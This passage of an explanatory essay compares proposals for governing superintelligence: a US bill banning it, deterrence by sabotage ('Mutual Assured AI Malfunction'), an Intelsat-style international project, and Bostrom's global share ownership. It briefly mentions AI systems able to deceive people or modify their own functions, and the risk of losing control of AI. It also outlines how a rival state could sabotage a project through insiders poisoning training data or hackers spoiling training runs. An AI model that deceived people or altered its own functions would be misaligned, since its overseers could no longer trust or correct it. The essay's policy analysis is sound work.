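The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that the sponsors themselves say AI already in use has these traits. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but if its wording covers common products, officials would have to choose which ones to act against.

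The ban would stop anyone from lawfully holding superintelligence, but it would move a good deal of power over ordinary AI from companies to the executive branch. Companies would need the department's approval before releasing an advanced model, and the president could dismiss the department's head. The expert board would only advise. A president could use the approvals to help friendly companies, or tell prosecutors to ignore a secret government project.

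The bill's effect on the race would depend on China. In the payoff table, a country that holds back while the other races gets the worst result. Roll Call reports that some people in the AI industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement for this reason. The bill would direct the government to pursue such agreements, and a strict American law might make American promises easier to believe. But China would have to judge whether Congress might repeal that law in a few years.

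The bill has not become law. When the sponsors introduced it, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred a more measured approach. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

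### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect China to treat an American crash project as a threat, but they doubt that voluntary restraint would work. Armed forces want capabilities that a treaty would prohibit, such as hacking, and without good inspections each side would suspect the other of cheating. Hendrycks and his coauthors instead expect countries to hold back because a rival could wreck any project that went too far.

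"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence as a compound in the American desert, supplied with chips under the Defense Production Act and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily find it. If the US lost control of its AI, China would be in danger, and if the US kept control, China would be at the mercy of the US. China would therefore have a reason to disable the project in either case.

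China could start by spying. It could then recruit an insider to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or a nearby power station, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centre. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

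Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. They think it already exists, because sabotage is fairly easy. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other how they would respond to a dangerous project, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals inspect them. AI systems might do some of the inspections and report only whether a site was keeping to the limits, without revealing its secrets.

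The main objection to sabotage is that it could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Katzke and Futerman argue that a limited attack on American data centres could lead to a wider conflict, because China might wrongly believe that the US would accept the damage. An American president who had lost a trillion-dollar project, and believed China was about to build its own, might retaliate with more than the sabotage of a Chinese data centre.

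The nuclear comparison also fails because it is less clear what would trigger a response. A missile launch is obvious, but AI improves in small steps, and there may be no clear moment when ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. China could attack a harmless commercial project by mistake, or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to help governments tell them apart. Deterrence was meant to make a treaty unnecessary, but these inspections would work only if the US and China agreed on what counts as dangerous, which is one of the hardest parts of such a treaty.

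Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Some sabotage works best if it looks like an ordinary software fault, but a threat deters only people who know about it. If an American project's training runs kept failing, its leaders might blame their engineers and carry on.

Sabotage would work best against a single national project, because an attacker could concentrate on one organization and perhaps one site. Disabling several companies with data centres across the country would take a larger attack and disrupt many more civilians. Merging the companies into one project might therefore make American development easier to deter, which should worry supporters who want a project so that the US wins.

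Deterrence would keep power divided between countries, but it does little to prevent the concentration of power within them. Foreign sabotage might delay a president's access to superintelligence, but it would not stop the president from abusing AI that already existed. It would also let foreign officials, whom American voters can't remove, decide when an American project had gone too far.

### An international project

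Writing for Forethought, MacAskill proposes that a group of countries build AGI together in a project modeled on Intelsat, the organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

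Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are home to essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might join later. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

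The US would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Only countries would vote, in proportion to their shares. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the US could decide them alone, which Forethought describes as "letting the US call the shots day to day".

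Major decisions, including what values to train into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US could block any of these decisions because the other countries together would have at most 48% of the votes. Any four of the nine founders could also block them, because the remaining five would be one short of the six needed.

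If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 68% of the votes. That exceeds the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so only the founders could stop the US from making them alone. Yet the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only the two-thirds vote and omits the founders' separate agreement.

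MacAskill also wants physical protection in case the US breaks the rules. Half the data centres would be outside the US, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a piece of the key, so that at least six would have to cooperate to unlock them. This would help protect the stored file from theft. But the weights have to be unlocked to run the model, and American soldiers could occupy a data centre on American soil while the model was running there. Much would then depend on whether another founder could still shut that data centre down.

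MacAskill admits that the US might not accept these switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

He gives several reasons for the US to join anyway. Other countries could share the cost, send their best researchers and promise the project priority access to scarce chips. They could also threaten to withhold equipment, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they think AGI is close and they could lose all influence over it.

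Part of the case for limiting the project to democracies comes from Forethought's note on world government. A survey covering 24 countries found that 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that going from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people matters far more than going from that coalition to all 8 billion. That is true of the number of people represented, but billions would still have no vote.

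The design gives allies a share of power over a few major decisions and leaves most others to the US. The president would presumably choose who casts the American votes, so Congress would gain no power unless it insisted on a role. Allies could still stop a president from making the AI loyal to himself if they found out and were willing to use their veto. That is a stronger check than a purely American project would have, because the president can't dismiss allied leaders.

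China's response is harder to predict. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to the AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty, while those that refused would lose all trade in AI. If China doubted that promise, a coalition with most of the world's chips would look at least as threatening as an American project, and Katzke and Futerman's argument about war would also apply to it.

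### Companies with shareholders worldwide

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would rather let people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies developing AGI. One or more corporations would develop it under rules set by the host country, probably the US. Anyone could invest, including China's government and citizens, though any one country might be limited to owning about 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies, impose special taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

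Bostrom hopes ownership would give powerful people a reason to protect the arrangement. A senator or a foreign official who owned shares would lose money if a president seized the company. He also thinks property law is more dependable than a new, untested institution. But shareholders would also have reasons to resist safety rules that reduced profits, which could make the companies harder to regulate.

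He argues that this would be fairer than a national project. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a US project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). A project that only Americans owned, in equal shares, would score about 0.96. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal but still extremely unequal.

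This comparison is more informative about profits than about power, because shares can carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If 1% of the shares were special, their holders would cast about 91% of the votes. Bostrom wants votes to be widely held too. But even if every share carried one vote, large investment firms would cast many of the votes for their clients. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street already control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies.

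Chinese investors would profit from an American success, so China might have slightly less reason to race. Bostrom doesn't think that is enough to make any rival give up its own project today. It might be enough if everyone came to believe that racing was extremely dangerous. But the US could still refuse to sell its best AI abroad, and dividends would do little to reassure a government that feared for its security.

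Bostrom's plan distributes profits more widely than control. The American government would keep the power to stop a model's development or release, and Bostrom expects that fast progress might require officials to work inside the company. The more closely officials and the company worked together, the more the arrangement would resemble a national project run through a contractor. Bostrom takes no position on whether to have one company or several, but in his single-company version the government might hold back competitors and let the company buy them, which would remove the rivals who could expose an abuse.

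Bostrom calls his model "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't have very high conviction in it. The model would be easier to start than a treaty or a coalition, since many AI companies and their suppliers already sell shares to foreigners. The promise not to nationalize is the hardest part to make credible. A new president could break an informal pledge and Congress could repeal a law, so Bostrom suggests putting some of the data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the US broke its word.
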